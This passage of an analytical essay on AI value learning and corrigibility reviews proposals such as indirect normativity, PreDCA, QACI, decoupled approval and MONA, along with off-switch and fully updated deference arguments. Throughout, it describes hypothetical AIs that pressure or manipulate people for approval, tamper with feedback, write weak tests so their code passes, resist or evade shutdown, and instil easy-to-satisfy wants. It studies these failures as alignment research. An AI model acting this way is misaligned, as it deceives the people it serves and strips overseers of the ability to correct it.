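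Counterfactual learning has an advantage over direct learning because it depends on how people come to give their answers, which the learner can observe. A direct learner never observes what is really right, so it can't learn from experience how people's answers relate to what is right, and its designers have to supply a likelihood model. If the same causes operate in the real world and the default one, a counterfactual learner can work out what people would have said, as it did with the user's corrections in the rocks-and-diamonds grid.

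### A simulated person with time to think

*Indirect normativity* is Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way of finding its goal instead of the goal itself. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) turns the idea into a mathematical definition. To Christiano's knowledge, this was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he does not think it solves the problem of controlling AI.

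In the definition, a person first produces a long string of data before the AI runs. The definition then selects the program most likely to have generated that string, using a prior that favours shorter programs. If the string is long and varied enough, the program should behave much like the person. A commenter on *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a critique of Christiano's approach, describes the result as functionally similar to an upload, a copy of a mind running on a computer. The definition gives this simulated person a secluded place to work, a powerful computer and a very long time to think. The AI tries to maximise a quantity determined by what the simulated person finally writes down.

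The AI can act on its best guess about the outcome of the simulation without running the simulation. The same commenter points out that people already make educated guesses about what they will think tomorrow.

Once the string exists, the AI can't change which program best explains it. Destroying every copy would only destroy the AI's own evidence. The simulated person doesn't hear from the AI either. Early readers of the proposal noticed that a subtler influence is still possible, because a simulated person with a powerful computer might predict what the AI will do with each possible answer. If those predictions affect the answer, then so does the AI's way of choosing actions, and the AI might favour a way of choosing that leads the person to write down something easy to satisfy. One remedy is for the simulated person to avoid modelling the AI, though a conscientious person would want to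 know what their answer would cause.

### Programs that were already running

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, proposes that an AI look in its own past for the people it should serve. *PreDCA*, an overview of a talk she gave, describes her protocol, Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. The AI treats the universe as something that runs programs, some of which are agents with goals. A precursor is an agent that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently. The AI finds its precursors, selects those likely to include its user, and chooses the policy that best serves the user's utility function. It infers this function from the user's program, favouring functions that are simple and that the user's behaviour serves unusually well.

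The method uses infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy's theory of how an agent can tell which programs a physical universe is running. The relevant programs were already running before anyone switched the AI on, so persuading the users, or even killing them, does not change the AI's goal. For example, if everyone in the valley came to love reservoirs, the AI would be no closer to achieving that goal.

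But someone else could manipulate the AI. If it came to believe that it lives in a simulation, it might mistake the people running the simulation for its user, because they could have prevented it from existing and so would also count as precursors. The classification stage is supposed to exclude such candidates, but anyone able to plant convincing evidence about the AI's origins could attack it by changing its belief about whose program matters, even though the utility function of each program is fixed.

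### The same day, over and over

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual intervals, or QACI, make do with a person and two computer files. Before the AI exists, the person receives a file containing a question and, perhaps a day later, saves a file containing an answer. The AI's goal then refers to answers the person never gave:

*answer*(*q*) = what the answer file would have contained if the question file had contained *q*

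A day is too short to work out what is right, but the person can answer with a page of notes and ask that it be the next question. Under the definition, the same person then receives the notes on the same morning, as if the earlier day had not happened. Repeating this allows months or centuries of thought, and the last answer can be a complete goal for the AI. Leake and Persson develop the mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* and believe they have filled in most of the critical details.

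Asking someone a real question can change their attitude, and hypothetical questions avoid this. *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (Armstrong, 2019) considers asking someone about their attitude to a violin. A real AI could ask one or two questions before the asking changed the attitude and "tainted" later answers, but a hypothetical questioner can put each question to the person as they were at the start. One reader wondered whether the original answers might be the tainted ones instead. This is a reasonable worry, since someone who has thought about the flooding for a week may see what they missed on the first day. QACI tries to get both benefits by starting the person unchanged each day and using notes to carry the thinking forward. The notes are its weak point, because a persuasive mistake on the third day could mislead the same person on every later day, with no colleague to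 object.

According to *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change*, which sets out the plans of Leake's research group, it is easier to point an AI at pieces of data, such as files, that are causally connected to a person than to define a diamond for it in terms of physics. But this gives the person power over what the AI does. If they wanted diamonds instead of anything humane, the AI would make diamonds. Another sketch of the scheme, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, would even let this past user decide which theory of rational choice the AI should follow.

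Putting a person beyond the AI's influence does not make them representative of human beings generally, which matters a good deal for an AI told to do what is right. *D*(0) covers human beings generally, so the person with the files would have to set aside their own preferences and work out what everyone else would have approved of on that day. Christiano's simulated person would face the same task.

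### Approving an action the AI did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) makes a more modest proposal, which keeps living people as judges but changes what they judge. In ordinary trial-and-error training, the AI acts and then someone rates the action. If the action distorts the rating, training reinforces the distortion. Under this proposal, the AI draws two actions independently from its current policy, carries out one, and the person rates the other.

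Suppose asking people honestly deserves an approval of 1 and pressuring them deserves 0, but people under pressure give 10 to anything they rate. The AI currently asks honestly half the time and pressures people the other half.

| What people rate | Average rating for asking honestly | Average rating for pressing |
|---|---|---|
| The action the AI took | 1 | 10 |
| A separately drawn action | 5.5 | 5 |

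Under ordinary training, pressing people easily beats asking honestly. With decoupled approval, both options benefit equally from the inflated ratings, and honest asking keeps a small lead equal to the share of the time that the AI already asks honestly. For an AI that presses people 99% of the time, the lead is only 0.01, so the AI would learn slowly but still in the right direction.

The protection depends on pressure raising all ratings equally. If pressure raised people's ratings of pressing but not of honest asking, pressing would average 5 and honest asking 1. Uesato and colleagues prove their results for a limited class of distortions, and ten years of broadcasts in favour of flooding would fall outside any class that treats all actions equally.

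Decoupled approval does help with the broadcasts in another way. Each rating covers a single step and is supposed to account for that step's consequences, so training gives the AI no credit in the first year for approval it will receive in the tenth. But if the broadcasts happen anyway, they will have changed the people who rate the flooding in the tenth year.

Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in a simulated three-dimensional world called REALab. The learning algorithm received feedback through the positions of blocks, which the agent could push to alter that feedback. Agents trained in the standard way learned to tamper, while those trained with decoupled approval learned to do the intended task. A program supplied the approval, so the experiment tested the learning rule but not whether people can judge actions they haven't seen.

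Later work kept the single-step ratings but dropped the separate draw. In *MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues trained language models to write tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught the models to write weak tests that their programs would pass. Training each step only on an overseer's rating of how useful that step would be later prevented this. But the overseer rates what the model actually did, so a single step that misleads the overseer can still earn a high rating.

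### What old records leave open

Definitions that look backwards are hard to apply to cases the old records don't cover. Suppose the AI could store the villagers' minds on computers before flooding the valley, and let them live on in a copy of their village. People with dispositions *D*(0) might approve of this on reflection or might be horrified, and nobody had voted on anything like it.

More records won't necessarily help. Evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than the other. If both accounts of *D*(0) predict the same letters, votes and diaries, no number of these documents will change the odds, and the AI's answer will depend entirely on its starting assumptions.

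de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem. People care about much more than their actions can show, so an AI has to predict the rest from a limited sample. He argues that it can, because human values have a rational structure in which some values generate others. An AI could use a model of how people reason to infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. If the records show that villagers opposed the reservoir because they wanted to go on living among their neighbours, the AI can consider whether stored minds would still be doing that.

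I think this is the right kind of answer, but it works best when the new question is about means. Whether a stored mind is still a neighbour depends partly on what the villagers valued, which they may never have had a reason to decide.

### A world nobody can visit

The AI can ask a simulated person any question, which seems to get around the gaps in the records, but it first has to know what the person is like. If it has already changed the people it studies, it has to infer what they were like before, and no one can observe a world without the AI to check the inference. If the AI underestimates the effect of its own broadcasts, it will count the approval they produced as genuine, and if it overestimates the effect, it will dismiss approval that people would have given anyway.

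Christiano's string of data avoids part of this problem, since the person finishes it before the AI starts. But, as the commenter on the critique acknowledges, the program that best explains the string has to be separable from the rest of the world. A person's typing depends on the room, the news and whoever interrupts them, so a program that reproduces the typing may include some of these too.

Designers can also make the default world partly real by picking some valleys at random, keeping the AI out of them, and comparing what people there say with what the AI predicted. Armstrong has proposed something similar for an AI that only answers questions. Its designers occasionally erase an answer before anyone reads it and score the AI only then, so it has nothing to gain from the effect of its answers on readers. Armstrong and colleagues count this "counterfactual oracle" as a version of their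 construction. The comparison in the valleys would be imperfect because news and people travel between them.

The default also has to happen often enough. Commenting on Armstrong's *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (2015), Christiano warns that conditioning on extremely improbable events can lead to strange beliefs. Suppose a random device keeps the AI off one time in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the device is faulty and keeps the AI off half the time. When the AI predicts what would have happened had it stayed off, a fault is about 500 times as likely as chance to be the reason. It would then be predicting what people write in the envelope during an hour spent looking for the fault. If the device keeps the AI off one time in a hundred, chance is about 20 times as likely as a fault, and the prediction is about a fairly normal hour.

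*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects more broadly that Christiano's proposal doesn't explain how to get from a person's existing choices to what they would want on reflection, and leaves that hard part to imaginary researchers. The critique proposes that scientists work out how people make decisions, identify the core of that process, and improve it by its own standards. The commenter replies that he would welcome such a method but that nobody has one yet. The objection still bears on the conditions *C*(0), because a person who spends centuries alone with a computer may become very strange even if the AI is kept out of the room.

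### Corrections that would never have come

An AI that listens only to people it hasn't influenced may ignore people who are right. Everitt and colleagues note that a counterfactual learner may disregard a real update to its reward function that people would not have made under the default. Suppose the AI surveys the valley, and the designers learn from its report that their account of good conditions left out everyone who can't read. They try to correct it, but the AI keeps using the old account because, if it had stayed off, there would have been no survey and no correction.

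A popular picture of correction makes this easy to miss. In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, an AI has to follow the instructions in a sealed envelope, and guesses that it should make paperclips. When its owner says the instructions are to make staples, it makes staples. This works because the owner is reporting what is in the envelope. The designers in the valley are instead reporting something they learned because the AI was on, which by definition could not have been in the envelope they would have filled without the AI.

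It is hard to remove this fault without losing the protection. The AI's survey and its broadcasts both change what people say, and a rule that ignores every change the AI causes ignores both. The designers could keep the corrections that follow from the survey by choosing a default in which the AI publishes an honest survey and then stops, since people in the default world would then make those corrections too. But the designers would have to foresee that a survey was needed and specify what makes one honest.

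Another option is to let the AI treat the correction as evidence about *D*(0), but this is direct learning, which again requires a likelihood model. With QACI, a hypothetical question can instead include the survey's findings, so that the person can consider them on the original morning. The AI then cannot influence the person's dispositions, though it may still have chosen which findings to record.

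Everitt and colleagues propose a compromise in which the AI is unaware of changes to its own learning process. This would at least let the designers replace a process that doesn't respond to their correction. But the AI's actions can still influence the people who choose the replacement. If it has been broadcasting for ten years for some other reason, they may replace a sound process with one that approves of the flood.

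## Whether the system can tell distorted human answers from sound ones

An AI that learns from living people must decide how much to trust each answer. Supporters of direct learning expect it to discount the answers it has distorted, while critics doubt it will know which ones those are.

### Readings without the weather

A forecaster can learn how reliable her barometer is by comparing its readings with the weather that follows. A direct learner sees only human answers and never observes what is right, so its designers have to supply its likelihood model.

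The usual choice, which Everitt and colleagues discuss, is to assume that people are noisily rational. The chance that someone picks option *c* is then proportional to:

exp(*β* × value of *c*)

People pick the best option more reliably when *β* is higher. If *β* is 1 and one of two answers is worth 2 more than the other, people give the better answer about 88% of the time.

This rule allows for random slips, but bribes shift everyone's answers in the same direction. An AI that uses the rule will treat a thousand paid answers as sincere ones with a few errors. Everitt and colleagues point out that data the agent has tampered with need not fit the rule. Even without tampering, people are hard to model well. *AssistanceZero* (2025), a paper on training AI assistants, notes that the models of people in earlier work can differ significantly from real human behaviour.

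### Two ways to misread a pressed answer

In the earlier choice between acts A and B, asking people honestly is worth 5.5, and pressing them, which makes them always say "A", is worth 5. Those figures assume that the AI knows what pressing does. It could be wrong about this in two ways.

A trusting agent believes that people tell the truth even under pressure. It predicts that they will say "B" half the time, so it expects 5.5 from pressing, the same as from asking. It might still press for some other reason, such as saving time. It then hears "A", becomes certain that A is right and does A. Since A is right only half the time, it gets 5 on average.

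An inconsistent agent, like the one Everitt and Hutter described, correctly predicts that people under pressure will say "A", but believes them when they do. It therefore expects to earn 10, which gives it a motive to pressure people, but it too gets 5.

| | Expects from asking | Expects from pressing | Gets from pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with a sound model | 5.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Trusting agent | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5 |
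| Inconsistent agent | 5.5 | 10 | 5 |

The inconsistent agent uses two numbers for the chance that someone under pressure says "A" when B is right. It uses 1 to predict the answer, so by Bayes' rule, hearing "A" should leave it 50% confident in A (0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5)). But it uses 0 to interpret the answer, which leaves it 100% confident (0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0)). It is 50% confident in A before pressing and expects to be 100% confident afterward, which violates conservation of expected evidence. Its learning is also riggable, because it expects to end up 50% confident in A on average if it asks and 100% confident if it presses.

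Designers can find this fault without knowing what is right, by comparing the agent's predictions with its updates. The trusting agent passes that test, but its mistake might show up in failed predictions. If it presses people on 20 unrelated questions and hears the answer it pressed for every time, it has seen a result that it gave a chance of about one in a million. But it can conclude that pressing distorts answers only if its model includes that possibility.

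Suppose the agent's model includes the possibility that pressing people distorts their answers, and the agent thinks it equally likely that pressing never does this or that it always makes people say "A". After one person says "A" under pressure, the agent is two-thirds confident that A is right. A hundred more such answers leave its confidence at two-thirds, because pressing distorts either everyone's answers or no one's. An agent that instead treats each answer as independent and 90% reliable reaches odds of 59,049 to 1 that A is right after five people say "A".

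A consistent agent can still have a motive to press people for answers if it trusts pressed answers more than polite ones. In the earlier interrogation example, harsh questioning was worth 5.5 and polite asking 5, because only harsh questioning always extracted the truth. An AI that wrongly believes pressing extracts the truth will press, hear "A" every time, get 5 and be certain it has done the right thing.

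### What more observation can't settle

Watching people for longer may not show an AI which of their answers are distorted. Suppose the inhabitants of the valley say "no" to the flooding when the AI asks quietly and "yes" when it presses them. They would give these answers if they opposed the flooding and pressure made them say "yes" insincerely, but also if they wanted the reservoir and were too shy to say so until pressed.

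*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this. It describes a person by a reward function and a planner, the rule that turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The AI observes only the behaviour. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is. So even an AI that knew what someone would do in every possible situation couldn't rule out any reward function. Whatever it did, its loss under some reward functions would be at least half the largest possible loss.

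Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward function together. Three absurd explanations turn out to be about as simple as any that fit:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and does it perfectly.
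- The person wants to do the opposite, and fails perfectly.

Any sensible explanation of a person's behavior has a mirror image of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite and the planner works against the wants it is given. An AI that relied on simplicity would therefore have no reason to favor what people care about over its opposite.

The proofs depend on choosing a reasonable programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that sensible explanations are longer than the absurd ones. They reason that a sensible explanation has to record many details about human error, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

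They conclude that an AI needs some normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people value or what counts as a mistake, and that it can't get these from observation. People must already share such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone has acted irrationally. It may also help to look at how a person reaches a decision. In one of the paper's examples, Alice calls in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. Her call is the same either way, but her reasoning differs. To use that difference, an AI would have to know what the parts of her reasoning stand for.

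The definition of rightness supplies some of the assumptions. By specifying the conditions *C*(0), it can give an informed and rested person's answer more weight than one given in a hurry. This helps when people are pressured or facts are withheld from them, but not in the case of the broadcasts.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider such cases in an appendix on overriding people's preferences, with examples that run from propaganda to brain surgery. The person's new behaviour could mean that they are rationally pursuing new wants, or that their wants are unchanged and the AI has stopped them from acting on those wants. Both explanations fit, and an AI may act on the first even if it thinks it very unlikely. Suppose leaving people alone is worth 50, and there is a 5% chance that wants the AI instils in them would count. The AI can choose wants so easy to satisfy that the result is worth 100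 if they count and 48 if they don't. Instilling them then has an expected value of 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 48 = 50.6, so the AI does it.

This agent is consistent and has correctly predicted how people will behave, but it is mistaken about the standard. Rigidification rules out this motive if the AI is certain that only *D*(0) counts, but a 5% doubt is enough to restore it.

### Learning the opposite of the truth

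The trusting agent is wrong about which answers people could have given, because it assumes that someone under pressure was free to say "B". Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied such mistakes in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021). In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet without noticing the cheaper, fuller packet nearby. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

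The researchers tested the idea with simulated people and robots in four small grids containing lava. The person demonstrated the best route from a limited set, and the robot inferred how much the person minded lava and delay. But the robot was wrong about which routes were in the set. The median loss was zero in every class of mistake tested, so the mistake often did no harm. But in the worst class, the average loss was 2.06, compared with 0.23 in the next worst, and the largest single loss was 24.7.

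The worst results came when the person had only bad routes to choose from but the robot assumed that better ones had been available. In one case, the person chose the slightly better of two bad routes. That route was the longest on the robot's list and had the most lava, so the robot inferred that the person preferred long routes and lava. Similarly, when B is right, an "A" given under pressure is the worst answer on the trusting agent's list, and it makes the agent certain that the wrong act is right.

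Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming that people had many options, because in their experiments this mistake tended to be milder than the opposite one. That advice won't help against manipulation, where the danger is that the AI overestimates how many options it left people.

### When to overrule people

People's answers can be wrong for many reasons, so an AI that always followed them would sometimes act wrongly. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to infer what the person wants and then acts on that. The paper proves that the second robot never does worse on average if its model is correct and it uses the model optimally. Always obeying is best only if the person's orders are never mistaken. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner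 take over when it is going too fast in snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident.

The results change if the model leaves out something people care about. Suppose an AI scores dams by a weighted sum of the electricity and jobs they provide. A small, a medium and a large dam provide one, two and three units of each. Whatever the weights, either the small dam or the large one scores highest, unless all three tie. The inhabitants ask for the medium dam because it is the largest that spares an old churchyard. No weights in the AI's model make that dam score above both of the others, so the AI will never build it, however often they ask.

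In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models were missing features like this obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

They also propose a check in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and works out how many of them it would have obeyed if each had been the first order it received. A robot that infers preferences in a certain simple way should nearly always obey a first order. If the robot would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it should go on obeying. In the simulations, this check helped robots whose models were missing features and did no harm to the others.

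*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that passes such a check and still fails. The robot puts two different acts, one better than the other, in a single category. It watches someone repeatedly choose the better act and predicts every choice correctly, but it can't tell the two acts apart. When it takes over, it performs the worse one. Similarly, an AI that had one category for free and paid approval could predict perfectly that people would seek approval before building dams, and then buy the approval it needed.

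Carey's main example concerns programming errors. An AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what a person values. In 10% of games, the programmers got a sign wrong, so the AI counts the −50 as 54. A faulty AI values the risky action at 2 or 54, both better than 1, so it takes that action whatever the person says. The person therefore gets −50 in 5% of games, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so people lose overall.

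Giving people a shutdown order doesn't help, because the faulty AI ignores it. If the programmers hard-wire the AI to obey that order, people can get an average of 0.9. But if the AI can avoid the situations in which the order works, it will. Milli and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes the robot's beliefs about what people value are correct. Carey prefers a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a system with no reason to remove it.

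### When people have nothing left to teach

An AI that is unsure what is right can have a reason to let people stop it, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued in 2017 using a game about an off-switch. An AI that is only 60% sure that flooding the valley is right does better to let people who know the answer decide, just as the direct learner did better to wait for the survey.

Suppose again that flooding is worth 10 if it is right and −10 if it is wrong. Let *p* be the AI's confidence that flooding is right, with *p* above one half, and let *e* be the chance that people decide wrongly, whichever answer is correct. Flooding is worth 20*p* − 10 and letting people decide is worth 10*p* − 10*e*, so the AI defers only if:

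*e* < 1 − *p*

A system that is 60% confident in its own judgment will defer to people who are wrong up to 40% of the time, but at 99% confidence it will defer only to people who are right more than 99% of the time.

This is reasonable if the AI's confidence is justified. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an essay on AI design, considers what happens if it isn't. An AI can stay on, learn everything people can teach it, and then act on its own conclusions instead of letting them decide. If it foresees this, it has a reason to avoid being switched off now. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. When its makers try to shut it down, it asks for their favourite colour, is told red, and goes ahead with red paperclips.

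In the valley, an AI that has read all the records and questioned everyone can predict who will protest and what they will say. The protests don't change its conclusion because it has already taken them into account. If its likelihood model was wrong, its conclusion may be wrong too, but it would interpret any further evidence people could offer in the same way.

The essay argues that designers can't prevent this by making the AI believe it can't learn what is right from people, because the AI defers only if it expects people to do well by the true standard. If their behaviour reflects that standard, the AI can learn from it, and if it doesn't, the AI has no reason to let them decide. Uncertainty that no observation can reduce doesn't help either, since the AI will pursue the average of the goals it is considering. The essay favours an AI that can believe its own reasoning will go wrong however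 much it learns, and that stopping is therefore best, but it offers no design for one.

### Russell's replies

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped develop the off-switch argument, answered these objections in an exchange with Yudkowsky that the paperclip article reports. He says an AI with more to learn will act cautiously and ask permission. In his view, it could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given the true goal a probability of zero, as they must have done with the paperclip AI. If the designers excluded the true goal but allowed one that was only 0.1% worse for people, people would probably still do far better than without the AI.

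Yudkowsky replies that an AI stops investigating when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain. He also thinks any learning rule people can currently state would end up far from what they value. The article concludes that the two disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of people that nobody can correct.

This can happen even if the true answer starts with a high probability. The trusting agent begins 50% confident that B is right, and one "A" given under pressure brings that to zero. Russell's condition is therefore not enough, and the likelihood model also has to allow for distorted answers. The agent that suspects pressing may distort answers does better, because it stays at two thirds and still has a reason to ask people it hasn't pressed.

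*The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that an AI can be unsure which reward function people have and still be sure that they have one. If people at the set date would have disagreed irreconcilably about the flooding, an AI looking for a single answer would treat one side's sincere views as noise.

### Recent formal work

*The Veto Variable* (2026) sets out three conditions for the off-switch argument. The AI must be appropriately unsure of its goal, people's decisions to intervene must reflect that goal well enough, and the AI must not be able to get the same information elsewhere. If it can get the information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

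The second condition depends on how the AI interprets what people do. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) study a robot that helps a woman build one of two shapes, A or B, from four blocks. She wants A. With two blocks in place, A needs a block at the side next, while B can continue with a block at the side or on top. Suppose the robot gives A a probability of only 25%. She places a block at the side, a move that is certain if she wants A and 50% likely if she wants B. The robot's probability for A rises to only 40%, so it completes B. Placing the block on top would rule out A, so neither move can correct the robot.

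This robot assumes that the person acts as if she were building alone. A robot that assumes she is trying to tell it something will reason that if she had wanted the other shape, she would have shown it by placing her block on top. It therefore takes the side block as a clear sign and builds what she wants. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works for a class of problems in which people can use different actions to signal different goals. The method gives people's signals more influence, which helps them correct an AI but also gives the AI more to gain or lose from signals it has distorted.

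Other researchers doubt that deference should depend on evidence at all. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something it has found on a walk but drops it when he asks. An AI could similarly prefer to keep going but also prefer to stop if someone asks it to. If a fully updated AI has already predicted the request, hearing it gives the AI a new reason to stop only if the AI cares about the request itself, and not just as evidence.

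Several designs build in deference to people. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks deference, keeping the off-switch available, and truthfulness strictly above the AI's ordinary task. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target for Reliable FMs* (2025) goes further by making people's ability to guide and correct the AI its only goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result works only for an AI that already pursues what people value, which nobody knows how to guarantee, and offers a way to modify any goal so that the AI accepts updates to it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also uses a strict ranking to solve the shutdown problem, but argues that an AI must represent uncertainty to defer.

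These designs protect people from an AI with a wrong likelihood model, but they also give more weight to what people currently say. After ten years of broadcasts, an AI that puts deference first will flood the valley if the inhabitants tell it to. One that relies on its own estimate of *D*(0) may refuse, but it may also refuse when the inhabitants are right and its estimate is wrong. Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of obedience while models of people are poor, which is good advice for an AI that has had little influence on them.

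## Whether informing people can be separated from manipulating them

An AI that learns from people has to interact with them, which changes them. Asking an inhabitant of the valley about the flooding may make her think about it for the first time, and answering her questions changes what she believes. Designers who want the AI to learn from undistorted answers have to decide which of these changes are distortions.

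### Talking modifies people

As Yudkowsky argues in *Morality as Fixed Computation*, an AI forbidden to modify its programmer could not even talk to him. If the designers forbid only a list of methods, such as drugs and surgery, an AI that gains by changing him will look for methods not on the list, and a superintelligence would probably find some.

A fixed standard removes this motive, but an AI can have other reasons to influence people. Yudkowsky points out in *User manipulation* that an AI that takes instructions will expect to do better if its users give it easy ones. Armstrong adds in *How much can value learning be disentangled* that even a friendly AI would care about people's mental states, because it would want them to be happy. An AI convinced that the flooding is right might persuade the inhabitants to accept it, to spare them distress, and so lose the objections that could have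 shown it was mistaken.

### The innocent disposition

Koons argues that there are no answers people would give if nobody had influenced them, so we can't compare their actual answers with those. He is criticizing theorists who tie morality to our actual dispositions and expect those dispositions to agree under ideal conditions. These theorists imagine that everyone has the same basic dispositions, untouched by upbringing, and would reach the same verdicts once they had all the facts. Koons calls this "the myth of the innocent disposition". Under ideal conditions, someone committed to animal rights would probably condemn eating animals, while someone else with the same facts and an equally vivid imagination might see nothing wrong with killing animals painlessly for food.

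Requiring ideal judges to have the right moral commitments would make the theory circular, because it uses the judges' responses to determine which commitments are right. Judges with no moral commitments would not help either, since Koons expects their responses to be too crude to settle much.

The fixed standard doesn't require people to be free of earlier influence, since *D*(0) includes the effects that parents, teachers and neighbours had on them by the set date. If the supporter of animal rights and the meat eater would still disagree under the conditions *C*(0), the standard has a gap of the kind Vallentyne tolerates. Koons gives a reason to expect many such gaps, but he doesn't show that influence always distorts an answer. Under the fixed standard, an answer is undistorted if it reveals what people with *D*(0) would approve of under *C*(0), whatever led them to give it.

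Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, finds a similar myth in the everyday idea of manipulation, which *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* traces to intuitions about free will. We feel that a person's choice is her own if it starts with her, and manipulated if it starts with someone else. But every choice has earlier causes, so it is hard to say where it starts. Comparing an answer with *D*(0) avoids this problem because the comparison depends on what the answer reveals, not on who set off the causes behind it.

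### Influence that improves an answer

Suppose Ruth asks an AI to plan her meals. She thinks there is nothing wrong with eating meat, though she has never looked into how farms raise the animals. The AI tells her, openly and accurately, how the animals live and the evidence that they suffer. She checks some of this, and a week later says that eating meat from such farms is wrong.

The AI has changed Ruth's verdict, but it may not have changed the dispositions behind it. She may already have been disposed to condemn causing animals needless pain, just as sugar is soluble before anyone puts it in tea. If so, the facts only brought that disposition out. Yudkowsky similarly thinks that moral arguments can change our deepest values, and even our idea of what counts as a moral argument, but that these changes all develop from a particular starting point.

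True information can therefore make an answer better evidence of the fixed standard. Suppose the AI thinks it equally likely that people with *D*(0) would condemn this meat or accept it if they knew the facts. Ruth's original answer is no evidence either way, because without the facts she would have accepted the meat in both cases. After a fair explanation, she has a 90% chance of condemning it if they would condemn it, and a 10% chance if they would accept it. When she condemns it, the AI's confidence that they would too rises from 50% to 90%.

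Now suppose the AI shows her a harrowing film instead. The film has a 95% chance of making her condemn the meat if people with *D*(0) would condemn it, and an 85% chance if they would accept it. It changes more minds than the explanation, but her condemnation now raises the AI's confidence only to 53%. An answer is informative to the extent that it still varies with *D*(0), however large or small the influence on it. To apply this test, the AI has to know the percentages, which are part of its likelihood model, and it can't check that model against what is really right.

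*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a conversation can shift moral verdicts in a direction chosen beforehand. In its experiment, 53 people rated the immorality of acts, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the first rating was above five and for strictness if it was below. Ratings in the lenient condition fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and those in the strict condition, which covered only 26 people, rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Two weeks later they were 6.8 and 4.7. Ratings hardly changed after conversations with a second chatbot that avoided moral topics.

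The chatbot always argued for ratings nearer the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people rate the same thing again. The control average mixed high and low ratings, so it could have hidden such a drift, though Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out. They also infer that participants didn't notice the persuasion, because participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. That is weak evidence, since people can notice an argument and still like whoever is making it. The study also never had a chatbot argue both sides of the same scenario with the same person. If a chatbot could win either way, the final rating would depend mostly on its instructions and would be poor evidence of what the person thinks.

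Even a fair explanation can make a person's later judgments harder to interpret. Koons observes that moral beliefs shape dispositions as well as express them. Once Ruth has condemned eating meat, she may be more likely to object that the reservoir will drown the valley's wildlife. The AI then has to work out whether she would have objected under *C*(0) anyway or is applying a commitment she picked up from the AI.

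### Manipulating with true statements

Honesty is not enough to prevent manipulation, because an AI could tell people the whole truth and still manipulate them by choosing the order of the facts. Armstrong points out that anyone explaining a complicated matter has to simplify it, leave things out and stress some points over others, and that a clever manipulator does the same.

A commenter on his post shows that true information can improve someone's beliefs but worsen her choice. The commenter's example is about two gambling machines, but the same numbers can be applied to Ruth. Suppose she will keep eating either pork or chicken and wants the animals to have had good lives. On some scale of welfare, she believes pigs score 2 and chickens score 1. The true scores are 2/3 and 1/2, so she overestimates both but rightly chooses pork. The AI then tells her all about pigs and nothing about chickens.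 She lowers her estimate for pigs to 2/3, still believes chickens score 1, and switches to chicken, which is the worse choice. The commenter would call this manipulation if the AI did it on purpose.

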